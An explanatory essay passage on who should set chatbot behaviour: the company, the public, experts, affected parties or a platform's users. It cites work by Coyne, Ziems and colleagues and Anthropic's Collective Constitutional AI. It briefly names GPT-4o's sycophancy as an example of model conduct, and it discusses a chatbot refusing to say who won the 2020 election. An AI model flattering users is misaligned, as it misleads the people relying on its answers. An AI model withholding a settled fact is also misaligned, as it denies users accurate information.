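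Coyne recommends separate procedures for different kinds of question. A company can choose its chatbot's tone itself, because the product is its property. The public should decide how the chatbot handles political controversies, such as whether it should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. Although the question of who won has a correct answer, Coyne argues that refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Giving the public this authority is risky, however, because a representative sample could vote to have the chatbot withhold a fact.

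Experts are the best judges of factual questions, and sometimes of a model's conduct, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. But expertise in medicine or AI doesn't settle how high a tax should be, and a panel of experts can be as politically skewed as any platform's users.

Developers could arguably also consult everyone a model affects, including people who never use it. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The doctors are the users, but an error may hurt the patient, and families, insurers and hospitals also have a stake. Because the list has no obvious end, Ziems and colleagues suggest starting with those most likely to be harmed and those with the least say in the design, though they offer no formula.

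The strongest reason to let a platform's model reflect its own users is that they chose the platform and are affected by the model's answers. A chatbot for a religious community or a political movement would be of little use to its members if its answers had to match the national average. A summary from Anthropic presents the ability to tailor models to specific communities as an advantage of Collective Constitutional AI. If people can choose between chatbots with different outlooks, each one can be slanted without everyone getting the same slant. This works best when a company says whom its model is meant to suit.

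Even if this argument is right, it doesn't make the volunteers' votes a fair measure of what users want. In the tax example, matching the votes to the platform's membership would still require counting each B vote six times as much as each A vote. The argument is also weaker for a chatbot whose answers reach people who didn't choose it. Grok's public replies on X, for example, may describe people who don't use Grok.
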